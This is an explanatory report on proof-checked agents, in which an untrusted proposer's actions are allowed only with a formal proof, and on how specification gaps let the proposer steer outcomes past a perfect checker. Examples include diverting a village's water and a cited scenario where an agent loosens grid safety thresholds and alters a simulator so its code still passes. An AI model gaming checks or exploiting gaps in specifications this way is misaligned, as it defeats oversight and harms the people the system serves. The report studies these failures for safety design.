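# Optimization pressure from an untrusted proposer in proof-checked agents

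## How a proof-checked agent works

A proof-checked agent is an artificial agent that carries out an action only when it has a formal proof that the action meets a fixed standard. It has two components, a proposer and a checker. The proposer searches for actions and writes the proofs, and it may be a very powerful program that nobody fully understands or trusts. The checker is a short program that reads each proof line by line and allows the action only if the proof is valid. If there is no valid proof, the agent takes a default action that its designers chose beforehand, which is often to do nothing. Researchers developed the idea as a model of how a machine could rewrite its own code, or hand its work to a more capable successor, without anyone having to trust the search that produced the change.

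Splitting the agent into a proposer and a checker makes sense because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of statements, each either an axiom or the result of applying a known rule of inference to earlier statements. Finding the right list can take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it mechanically. The agent's builders can therefore put all their care into the small checker and leave the large proposer unexamined. This leaves open how much the proposer can still bring about even if the checker never makes a mistake.

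### From observation to action

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, write the agent in three lines of pseudocode. The program runs the proposer on the current observation and the default action, and the proposer returns a command and a proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the program outputs the command. Otherwise it outputs the default. Kumar and Fallenstein describe the proposer as "sophisticated, untrusted code" and the checker as "simple, trustworthy code". The original papers call these the suggester and the verifier, and the whole agent a suggester-verifier agent.

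That architecture dates from 2014, when Fallenstein and Soares described it using a deliberately small model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent makes one observation and takes one action. The proposer is a deterministic algorithm that can affect the world only by returning either an error or an action with a purported proof. If it returns an error or an invalid proof, the agent carries out its fallback, the action that a fixed policy prescribes for that observation. An action determines the agent's next internal state as well as outputs such as a command to a robot arm, so a decision to rewrite the agent's own code goes through the same check.

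The design descends from the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher. The searcher generates pairs of code that would alter the machine and a proof about that code. The proof must establish what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, that running the new code now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. The initial program contains, as axioms, everything the proofs rely on: how the hardware changes state from one step to the next, what counts as reward, how the environment may respond, and what the machine is to maximize.

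"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search, so the comparison takes into account every better rewrite that the Gödel machine might find later. Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem from this: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes has higher utility than waiting for another one. The utility a rewrite must exceed therefore depends on how good the rest of the search would be.

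Fallenstein and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allow designers to set a fixed standard that a proposed action must beat. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier agent, and so on without end. They found that this makes the target theorem very hard to prove, because the checker cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, the continuing machine could "prove" anything and might happen to follow an optimal policy, so no proof can establish that a given action is strictly better than continuing. A simple fallback such as "do nothing" avoids this problem.

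Most of the later work addressed a different problem. An agent that builds a successor with its own checker must prove that whatever the successor's checker accepts is true, but theorems by Gödel and Löb prevent a consistent theory from proving this about itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were still working on this problem in *Understanding Trust* (2025), for agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

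### The meliorizing criterion

The mathematical statement that the proposer has to prove about an action is the formal criterion. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, gives the version that matters most here. He calls agents that use it "meliorizing", from the Latin for "better", because they take the fallback as given and try to improve on it. An action a may run only if the proposer supplies a valid proof of this sentence:

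E[U | o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | o, do(A := fallback(o))]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- U is the utility function, a formal rule that assigns a number to each way things might turn out. Higher numbers are better.
- E[U | …] is the expected value of U: the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given whatever stands to the right of the bar.
- o is the observation that the agent has just made.
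- A is the point in the causal graph where the agent acts. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and the agent is one node in it.
- do(A := a) means that the agent's node is set to a by intervention. The expectation concerns what follows from taking the action, which can differ from what one would infer on merely learning that somebody had taken it.
- fallback(o) is the action that the fallback policy prescribes after observation o.

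This means that, given what the agent has seen, doing a is at least as good in expectation as doing the default. The probabilities come from a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment, and the proposer's proofs are relative to that model. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, a single function, EU(o, a), gives the expected utility of each action after each observation and "contains essentially all of our agent's model of the environment".

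The agent needs only a definition of the function in the language of the proofs and a proof of which side of the inequality is larger. It doesn't have to compute either side. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling a subroutine's speed, which may be provably worth the moment it takes to install the faster code even if the exact utility of the change is unknown.

Soares describes a passing action in words as one that yields more expected utility than the fallback, but his formula requires only at least as much. The Gödel machine has both strict and relaxed versions of this condition. This report uses Soares's formula from here on, so the fallback itself passes, as does any action that the world model rates exactly as high as the fallback.

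### A greenhouse with five actions

Suppose an agent looks after seedlings in a greenhouse. At noon, it observes that the temperature inside is 34 °C. Its utility function U is the share of seedlings alive the next morning. Its world model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a calm afternoon and 0.3 to a storm, and it lists the share that would survive under each of five actions. The fallback is to leave the vents as they are.

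| Action | Survival if calm (0.7) | Survival if storm (0.3) | Formal expected utility | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vents as they are (fallback) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| Open one vent | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 | yes |
| Open all the roof vents | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.80 | yes |
| Divert the village's whole water supply to the misting lines | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| Switch on the heaters | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |

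A proof for the roof vents takes a few lines. It uses the two probabilities and the survival shares from the axioms to calculate the expected survival share with the vents open (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80), does the same for the fallback (0.50), and concludes that 0.80 ≥ 0.50. The vents open once the checker has confirmed each line.

If the proposer instead sends "open one vent", with an equally short proof that 0.55 ≥ 0.50, the checker confirms that too, and one vent opens. The checker receives only one action and its proof, with no list of alternatives. The criterion doesn't require the best available action, so 0.50, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90 all pass.

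To turn on the heaters, the agent would need a proof that 0.20 ≥ 0.50, and no valid proof of that exists unless the axioms contradict each other. If the proposer sends a forged proof or gibberish, the checker rejects it and the vents stay as they are. They also stay as they are if the proposer crashes. So by varying what it sends, the proposer can bring about any of the outcomes in the first four rows, but never the one in the fifth.

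This toy example is far too easy in one respect, because anyone could read the whole table and pick a row by hand. People designed these agents for cases where the list of possible actions is astronomically long, many of the actions are computer programs, and no one has seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

### What a perfect checker guarantees

A checker is sound if whatever it accepts as proved follows from its axioms and satisfies the formal criterion relative to them. Soundness does not guarantee that the axioms are true. If the greenhouse model puts the chance of a storm at 0.3 and the true chance is 0.9, a proof about the roof vents can be valid and the seedlings can still die, because the error is in the world model rather than the checker.

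If soundness holds and the axioms are true, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least that of the fallback. If the agent carries out the fallback, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it carries out some other action, there is a valid proof that this action does at least as well, and the conclusion of a valid proof from true axioms is true. Fallenstein and Soares give essentially this argument, with the condition that "the theorems of T are actually true", where T is the theory in which the agent does its proofs, for instance standard set theory.

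The argument does not depend on how the proposer works, so it holds whether the proposer is brilliant, broken or malicious. This generality is its main appeal. But the guaranteed score is only a minimum, and the proposer can always limit the agent to it. In the greenhouse, the guaranteed score is 0.50 and the best available score is 0.90. The criterion lets the proposer determine where in that range the agent ends up.

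The accepted set contains every action for which a valid proof exists and can be supplied. In the greenhouse it has four members. In general, nobody can list its members, because they depend on the checker's axioms and on which proofs someone can find. An excellent action is left out if nobody can prove that it is excellent. Schmidhuber acknowledges this limitation in the Gödel machine, which must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because time and memory run out. A better proposer can reach more actions because it finds proofs that a weaker one would never find. Designers who test their criterion with a weak proposer therefore see only the part of the accepted set that it can reach.

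Assuming a perfect checker is fairly reasonable, at least for the logic. HOL Light, a program for checking proofs in higher-order logic, has a logical core of about 400 lines of code, according to Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. Harrison verified a detailed but imperfect model of that core, which left out the rules for introducing new definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also produced an implementation in CakeML, a programming language with a formal specification, and a machine-checked proof that the implementation follows the rules. Software this small and well studied comes close to a perfect checker, and treating the checker as infallible keeps attention on problems that no improvement to the checker would fix.

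The agent around the checker is much less finished. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) envisioned a system that could replace itself, including the mechanism of replacement, and still always satisfy some safety property. Two years later, they were trying to build one in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can construct, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. They had a design and part of a correctness proof. They estimated that the remaining work would take about four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools.

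Fallenstein and Soares say that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment. They defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they think it likely that much of what goes wrong in proof-based agents would also go wrong in other kinds. MIRI's later announcement, *New report*, describes formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning but calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on it. The guarantee is therefore best read as an upper limit on what checking can do under favorable conditions. If a proposer can get unwanted results past a perfect checker with a fully formal criterion, a less rigorous version of the same arrangement will hardly do better.

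### Why the proposer is left free

The designers rely on the proposer for any benefit the agent produces, so they don't restrict it to, say, ten approved actions, even though that could make the agent safer. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an advanced AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", and they assign the two halves to different components. The fallback and the checker are responsible for "not destructive", and the proposer for "beneficial". A fallback of doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world, but it accomplishes nothing, and nobody knows how to write down a policy that would solve the world's hardest problems. The designers have some reason to think the proposer will find better actions than they could.

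A proposer that only produced actions its designers had foreseen would be of little use for that purpose. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates the general point with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched, and from this they concluded that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. According to MIRI, an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Both sources discuss one agent approving the design of another, but the reasoning also applies to a proposer. People who want actions they could not have found themselves have to accept that they cannot list those actions in advance.

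Deep Blue's programmers had reason to believe they knew what its search was aiming at, but a proof-checked agent is supposed to work without any such belief about its proposer. This seems acceptable because the agent's formal expected utility is guaranteed to be no lower than the fallback's, whichever proposer it uses. On paper, restricting the search therefore gives up benefit without making the agent safer. That is correct if "safety" means only this guarantee. Whether it is correct about anything the designers care about depends on what the formal criterion leaves out.

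### What is left to the proposer

The intended goal is what the designers wanted the formal criterion to capture. The people who set up the greenhouse wanted healthy seedlings and drinking water for the village, but they did not think to include the water, so their utility function counts only seedlings. Any difference between satisfying the formal criterion and satisfying the intended goal is a specification gap. The checker cannot detect such a gap because its input does not include the intended goal. Kumar and Fallenstein regarded specification as the main thing missing from the whole effort. They put "Specifications Needed!" first on their list of needs and called proofs about AI systems premature while it remained unclear what to prove.

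A sound checker rejects invalid proofs, but the proposer can still influence what the agent does in two ways. It can propose an action that meets the criterion but that nobody wanted, such as diverting the village's water, with a correct proof that more seedlings will live. It can also choose which of the passing actions to submit, as when it proposes opening one vent and leaving the roof shut. The designers could address the first problem by including the village in U, and the checker would then reject the diversion if its score fell below 0.50. This would not solve the second problem. Even if U matched the designers' wishes exactly, three actions would still be "at least as good as leaving the vents alone", and the proposer would still choose among them.

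## How a formal goal departs from the intended one

The greenhouse criterion omitted the village's water. In a larger system, a gap between what a proof establishes and what the designers wanted can arise at several points, including the description of the environment and the wiring of the machinery. A power grid is a good example because engineers already write formal safety limits for grids and prove properties of them.

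### A grid controller with a proof

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) requires frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of its nominal value and the voltage at each bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect) to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Outside these limits, protective relays may disconnect equipment, which can cascade into a blackout. The paper's filter changes the existing controllers' commands as little as it can to keep the grid within the limits. A separate program computes an envelope containing every state the modeled grid could reach. If the whole envelope lies within the limits, the modeled grid is safe.

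Engineers have also split grid control into trusted and untrusted parts. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a baseline controller with a safety proof, and a module that switches between them. These correspond to the proposer, the fallback and the checker, except that the switching module monitors the system's state instead of checking a proof for each action.

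Suppose that a proof-checked agent runs a national grid. Every five minutes, the proposer submits an action a, which is a set of instructions to generators and switches, along with a proof of this sentence:

P(all frequencies and voltages stay within limits from time 0 to T | o, do(A := a)) ≥ 1 − δ

T is the time horizon, and δ is the probability of failure the designers will allow. The condition inside the brackets is a safety predicate, which an outcome either meets or doesn't. Unlike Soares's criterion, this one doesn't include a comparison with the fallback.

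The proof starts from axioms about how the grid responds and from the instrument readings in o. The proposer derives the inequality, and the checker confirms each line. Software then turns a into signals that open valves and trip breakers. If the checker is perfect, the derivation introduces no error, so any gap between the formal goal and the intended one arises either in the statements the designers wrote or in the steps between the symbol a and the machinery.

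### Where the gaps enter

The formula doesn't mention customers. If the proposer disconnects a large city and shuts down the generators that supplied it, the rest of the grid may stay within its limits, and in that case the action passes. A utility function can go wrong in the same way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) imagines an agent that maintains a utility company's grid software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. If U counted only outages and the world model left out damage to equipment, a proposer could supply a valid proof for the looser thresholds.

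The axioms of the world model simplify the grid, so a proof holds for the real grid only as far as the simplifications do. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019) replaces the power-flow equations with third-order Taylor approximations, polynomials that closely match the originals near one operating point. For example, the third-order approximation of sin x around zero, x − x³/6, is off by about 0.05% at 0.5 radians and by more than 25% at 2 radians. Such approximations are least accurate during large disturbances, when people most need the limits to hold.

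Albustami and colleagues keep the full equations but assume smooth behavior, which excludes hard limits on equipment and deadbands (ranges in which a controller does not react). They also had to narrow the range of disturbances. Their theory allows any disturbance whose size and rates of change stay within set bounds, but the bounds implied by an ordinary rise in load also allowed swings about ten thousand times larger than anything realistic. They therefore certified safety only for a 2% rise in load with a forecast error of about 1%. The certificate doesn't apply if a large power station fails during those seconds.

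The do(A := a) in the formal criterion stands for a deliberate change, which creates a further problem for designers who learn the world model from data. As Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a model that predicts what is likely to happen may not predict the effects of such a change. A model trained on records of a grid under human control may predict those records well and still be wrong about the effects of an instruction that no human operator ever gave.

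Some quantities are missing from the model altogether. Many grid models use Kron reduction, which simplifies the equations by eliminating variables, including the bus voltages, so designers who use such a model can't write down a voltage limit. The safety constraint in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for network systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) bounds frequency deviation but not voltage magnitude.

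The blackout in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how much such a constraint can miss. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, an expert panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. These led to fast voltage increases and a cascade of generator disconnections. A proof in a model without voltages could not have ruled out those increases. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* also lists poor visibility of distributed generation, such as rooftop solar panels, among the root causes. So a quantity can be missing from the observation o even when the world model has a variable for it.

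Albustami and colleagues report two certificates, one covering voltages on a four-generator network for 1.5 seconds and the other covering frequencies on a ten-generator network for 2.5 seconds. By comparison, the Iberian cascade lasted about ninety seconds. With T set to 2.5 seconds, a proposer could use up every reserve on the grid to keep it within its limits for that long, and the proof would be valid even if the grid failed immediately afterward.

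The probability bound can be misleading because it applies to each action separately. At one action every five minutes, the agent takes 105,120 actions a year. If δ is one in 10,000 and the proposer always chooses actions with that probability of failure, the grid leaves its limits about ten times a year. Reducing this to one failure in ten years would require a δ of about one in a million.

The model itself may also be wrong, and the bound doesn't cover that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees relative to a world model. It says that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a policy with a proof over n steps should meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 20-millisecond steps and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.99% after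 2.5 seconds but only about 1.3% after a day. The real grid may do much better than this lower bound, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

Finally, the formal action has to be connected to equipment. In the mathematics, a command takes effect at once. In the simulations by Albustami and colleagues, the filter had 20 milliseconds to compute each command. It met that limit on average, but in the most severe case one computation took 87 milliseconds, and by then the grid was no longer in the state the command was computed for. Physical properties of the hardware can also break the connection entirely, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited them to hack formally verified systems.

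### What happens to attributes left out of the objective

Designers can repair each of these omissions once they notice it, but they will miss some. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens to the things designers leave out of a goal when an agent optimizes that goal.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the human's utility U rises with each one. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world to maximize proxy utility.

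Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, which would loosen the constraint, and use the slack to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase proxy utility, so the state could not be final.

An inverter, which connects a battery or solar farm to the grid, can supply two attributes that designers value. Active power p supports frequency, and reactive power q does no work itself but helps operators control voltage. The inverter's rating limits the two together, so a rating of 10 means p² + q² ≤ 100. Suppose that neither can be negative, that the designers value both equally, so U = p + q, and that the proxy contains only p.

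| p (in the proxy) | q (left out) | U = p + q |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

If the inverter starts in the top row and the robot works down the table, the proxy improves at every step. U rises at first, peaks at 14.14 where p and q are equal, and ends below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a content-recommendation example with four attributes and the same sum-of-squares constraint. The human eventually lost utility whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

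A fall from 12.4 to 10 is not a disaster, and the first theorem doesn't imply one, since utility may still be acceptable at the floor. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses, which is that for every utility level u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is closed and bounded. If this holds, then for any u, optimizing any incomplete proxy drives utility to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse is also true. Roughly, the condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

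When returns diminish, optimizing only one of two valued quantities can greatly reduce total utility. Suppose p + q ≤ 10 and utility is U = (1 − e^(−p)) + (1 − e^(−q)), so increasing either quantity always raises U, but by less and less. An equal split gives U ≈ 1.99. A robot that maximizes p alone pushes q to its minimum, which leaves U at about 1 if that minimum is 0, about −146 if it is −5, and about −22,000 if it is −10.

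### When the objective becomes pass or fail

A proof-checked agent doesn't have to maximize anything. Soares's rule, applied to the inverter with p as the formal utility and the top row of the table as the fallback, accepts an action if p is at least 2.8. This is a threshold criterion, which requires a score to reach a fixed level and doesn't reward exceeding it.

The first theorem no longer holds after this change. Its proof needs a robot that always gains by giving up a little q for a little more p, and above the threshold the robot gains nothing from this trade. q can still fall to its floor because the other assumptions hold. The designers still care about q, the criterion still omits it, and p and q still compete for the same capacity. So the conclusion weakens from "q will fall to its floor" to "q can be anything from its floor up to whatever the constraint allows".

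A proposer that only has to pass the check can produce a worse result than full optimization. The accepted set includes the best state, where p and q are both 7.07 and U is 14.14, but it also includes p = 2.8 with q = 0, where U is only 2.8. The optimizer would have ended at U = 10, and the fallback is worth 12.4. The optimizer does better than this worst case because it uses the capacity it takes from q to raise p, while a proposer that only has to pass can waste that capacity.

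Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell encountered the same difficulty when they let the human update the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot is a worst-case one, which makes tiny gains in the proxy while causing enormous losses elsewhere, the human's best move is to switch it off immediately. To get a more useful result, they had to assume an efficient robot, one that destroys no resources. Designers can't justify that assumption for an untrusted proposer. A high threshold limits the waste but brings back the optimizer's result, because only q = 0 passes if p must reach 10.

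Low floors are also dangerous under a pass/fail criterion. In the example with diminishing returns, a threshold on p does not stop q from reaching −10. Whether the loss is small or terrible depends on how bad the omitted quantities can get, and the criterion contains no information about that.

### What more proof can and cannot close

More effort on proofs would close some of the gaps in the grid example. Albustami and colleagues checked one condition of their main theorem at only 30 random points near the normal operating state, which they acknowledge is not a full proof. Someone could prove the condition for the whole region and also extend the time horizon. The 2.5-second certificate took about eight minutes to compute, so at the same rate a ninety-second one would take about five hours.

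The attempt might still fail. After 2.5 seconds, the envelope of reachable frequencies was about 0.11 Hz wide, and if it keeps widening it will eventually cross the limits, even if the real grid stays within them. On a 140-bus network, a preparatory computation did not finish in a practical amount of time. Both problems are in proving the formal statement, which everyone can already write down.

| Where the gap enters | What more proof could do | What would stay open |
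|---|---|---|
| Safety predicate or utility function | Show that it implies another, simpler formula | Whether either formula matches the intended goal |
| Axioms of the world model | Bound the approximation errors; cover limiters and deadbands | Whether the equations describe the actual grid |
| Omitted quantities | Add a known quantity and prove limits on it | Which quantities nobody has thought of |
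| Time horizon | Extend T from seconds to minutes | How far ahead the designers care |
| Probability bound | Lower δ, or bound a whole year at once | How much risk is acceptable; whether the model's probabilities are right |
| Formal action to physical action | Verify the control software and its timing | Whether the equipment matches its design |

Measurement can help with some of the entries in the last column. Engineers can trip a generator on purpose and compare the frequency with the model's prediction, or time how long a breaker takes to open. These tests can give very strong evidence about the grid, but not a proof.

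Neither proof nor measurement of the grid can establish that the criterion matches the intended goal. A checker can only check formal statements, and that claim isn't one. To make it formal, the designers would have to write a second formula for what they meant and prove that the criterion implies it. They might prove, for instance, that if all frequencies and voltages stay within limits, no relay cuts off a customer. That would be worth doing, because the second formula is closer to what people care about and easier to judge. But the second formula might not match what the designers meant either, so at some point a person has to read a formula and decide whether it is right.

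Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern formulas that a theory can state but can't prove. The obstacle here is different, because the intended goal has no formula to prove.

Designers could try to avoid this problem by making human judgment part of the criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues mention predicates defined by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Such a formula could cover the city without power, the ruined equipment and many other outcomes that no engineer had listed. However, the world model would then have to include those humans, and a proof about their judgments would be only as reliable as the model of them. This moves the gap from the goal to the axioms. That may be an improvement, since people can test predictions about human judgments, but someone still has to decide that this group's verdict is what the designers want.

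### Excluding only catastrophe

One reply is that a safety criterion only has to exclude catastrophe, not capture everything people value, and can leave the proposer free in other respects. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so a safe machine may refuse to do many harmless things. They also require that a specification have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy it completely and there is no reason to optimize further. But they warn that a proxy for harm may work in normal situations and fail once a strong planner optimizes against it, so the specification may have to be very accurate. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write adequate specifications for open-ended tasks.

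For the grid, the catastrophe would be a loss of supply over a wide area. The limits on frequency and voltage are already a criterion of the kind recommended in the reply, since nobody thinks they express everything a grid is for. Given true axioms and a long enough horizon, a proof that voltages stay below 1.05 would rule out a runaway rise like the Iberian one, even if the designers hadn't foreseen the combination of causes behind it.

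Designers would, however, have to include voltage in their list of catastrophes. The Iberian blackout was the first ever caused by overvoltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), so a list based on earlier blackouts could have left it out.

The designers would also have to deal with the disconnected city, a catastrophe that the limits permit. A rule that no customer may lose power would forbid operators from cutting off a few districts to save the rest, which they may need to do in an emergency. So the designers have to say how many customers may lose power, for how long, and whether a hospital counts the same as a warehouse, which are the questions of value that the reply was supposed to avoid.

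Marklund and colleagues concede that designers can usually patch an objective against any one failure that they have identified. Their objection is that there are too many possible failures to list, and they prove a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here r* is the reward function that the designers intend, r̂ is the one they give the agent, and I is the number of bits that r̂ carries about r*. The quantity p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the level of reward that counts as safe exceeds what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective.

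The size of the bound depends on its inputs. If the safe level is 0.5, the arbitrary level 0.01 and p one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real grid. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes its reward and that the values of outcomes are independent of one another, or at least independent between clusters. It therefore doesn't apply directly to a bounded criterion like the voltage limits, where one inequality excludes a huge number of bad outcomes.

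A conservative criterion can reject commands that would prevent a worse failure, as one of the simulations by Albustami and colleagues illustrates. They raised the load on the ten-generator network by 20%. Under its ordinary controllers, the simulated grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds. With the filter, it survived, although some voltages briefly left the permitted range. A checker that required proof that the voltages would stay within limits would therefore have rejected the filter's commands, since no such proof could exist. If the fallback was to leave the ordinary controllers in charge, the grid would then have collapsed.

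## Specification errors in machine-checked software and mathematics

Nobody runs a national grid on proofs, so the grid example had to combine real engineering with invented incidents. But programmers have proved large, real programs correct by machine, and other people have then searched those programs for bugs. Their results show where the gaps occur in practice and whether any bug was in a part that a valid proof covered.

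Knowing how people found each gap also helps in judging what an untrusted proposer might do. Programmers acting in good faith sometimes overlook a case, and ordinary use exposes the gap. Undirected search, such as feeding a program millions of random inputs, can expose others. Someone can also search deliberately, by trying to build something that passes the check but is still wrong. Finding few gaps through random testing is weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find.

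### Sixteen bugs around three proved systems

A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers and has to keep working when a machine crashes or a message is lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs, which range from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers in agreement, so that they look like a single server to users. Chapar stores values under names and provides a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

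The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and the specifications, disrupting the network and the file system while the servers ran, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools around the prover could report success for an incorrect program |
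| Shim layer | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Proved protocol code | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disks. Every bug in it came from a mismatch between what this code did and what the proof assumed.

One of the Chapar bugs shows how this can happen even when the proof is valid. The algorithm's designers had assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent their updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose client A stores "NA" under a name and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. The network then delivers a second copy of A's first message to a third server, which applies it again and overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C, reading from that server, finds the reply but not the request that prompted it.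 The proof was supposed to rule this out, but it does so only if the network never duplicates a message. In a proof-checked agent, the assumption of a reliable network would be a false axiom in the world model.

Two of the three tool bugs could lead the tools to pass an incorrect program. A perfect checker would not have these two bugs, but all the others could still occur.

The zero in the last row of the table is strong evidence, because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs and found many in the records of mature systems without proofs. The other rows are less certain, because three research prototypes are a small sample and nobody knows how many bugs the researchers missed. The gaps were accidents, and most needed only an ordinary event, such as a server restart or a lost message, to cause harm. They were in the specifications, shim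 layers and auxiliary tools, which usually came to only a few hundred lines. A testing kit that the researchers built for those parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding the bugs, so this figure doesn't show how well it would do on a new system.

### A verified compiler under random testing

Six years earlier, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. Several compilers translate each program, and a script runs the results and compares the outputs. If the program has only one correct meaning and the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Most of the work went into ensuring that each program had only one correct meaning, since the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined and another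 52 unspecified.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what a program does. The CompCert bugs were in parts the proof didn't cover.

The proved parts of CompCert did much better. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), all the other compilers had bugs in the middle end, the stage that optimizes code, but CompCert had none there. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

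Yang and colleagues nevertheless warn that a verified compiler is only as good as the formal descriptions of its source and target languages, which are complex and easy to get wrong. Csmith could expose such an error only if it happened to generate a program that depended on it. Random generation rarely produces very unusual programs, but someone who had studied the descriptions might write the necessary program directly. Six processor-years of testing without a wrong-code error are therefore good evidence that random search will rarely find one, but much weaker evidence that a deliberate search would fail.

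### What language models leave out

Experts wrote the specifications for CompCert and the distributed systems. Language models now write many specifications, and *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it. The researchers started from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with a fix by human programmers and a set of tests. For each report, the researchers produced a formal specification of the correct behavior, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification.

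They then gave the reports to Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic. On its own, the model produced fixes that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the reports. When it also received the correct specification, the figure rose to 95.1%, averaged over three verification tools. When it had to write the specification itself and prove that its code met it, it did no better than without one.

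A panel of three AI auditors passed only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote from the report and the existing code alone. The most common defect, in 42.5% of cases, was a lack of faithfulness, meaning that the specification covered only part of the behavior the report called for. If a repair requires changes to two functions and the specification describes only one, the proof for that function can be correct while the other stays broken. The omitted function is like the omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because nothing in the criterion constrains it.

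By comparison, only 3.9% of the specifications were too weak about the functions they did describe. Models seem fairly good at specifying precisely what they choose to include, but much worse at choosing what to include.

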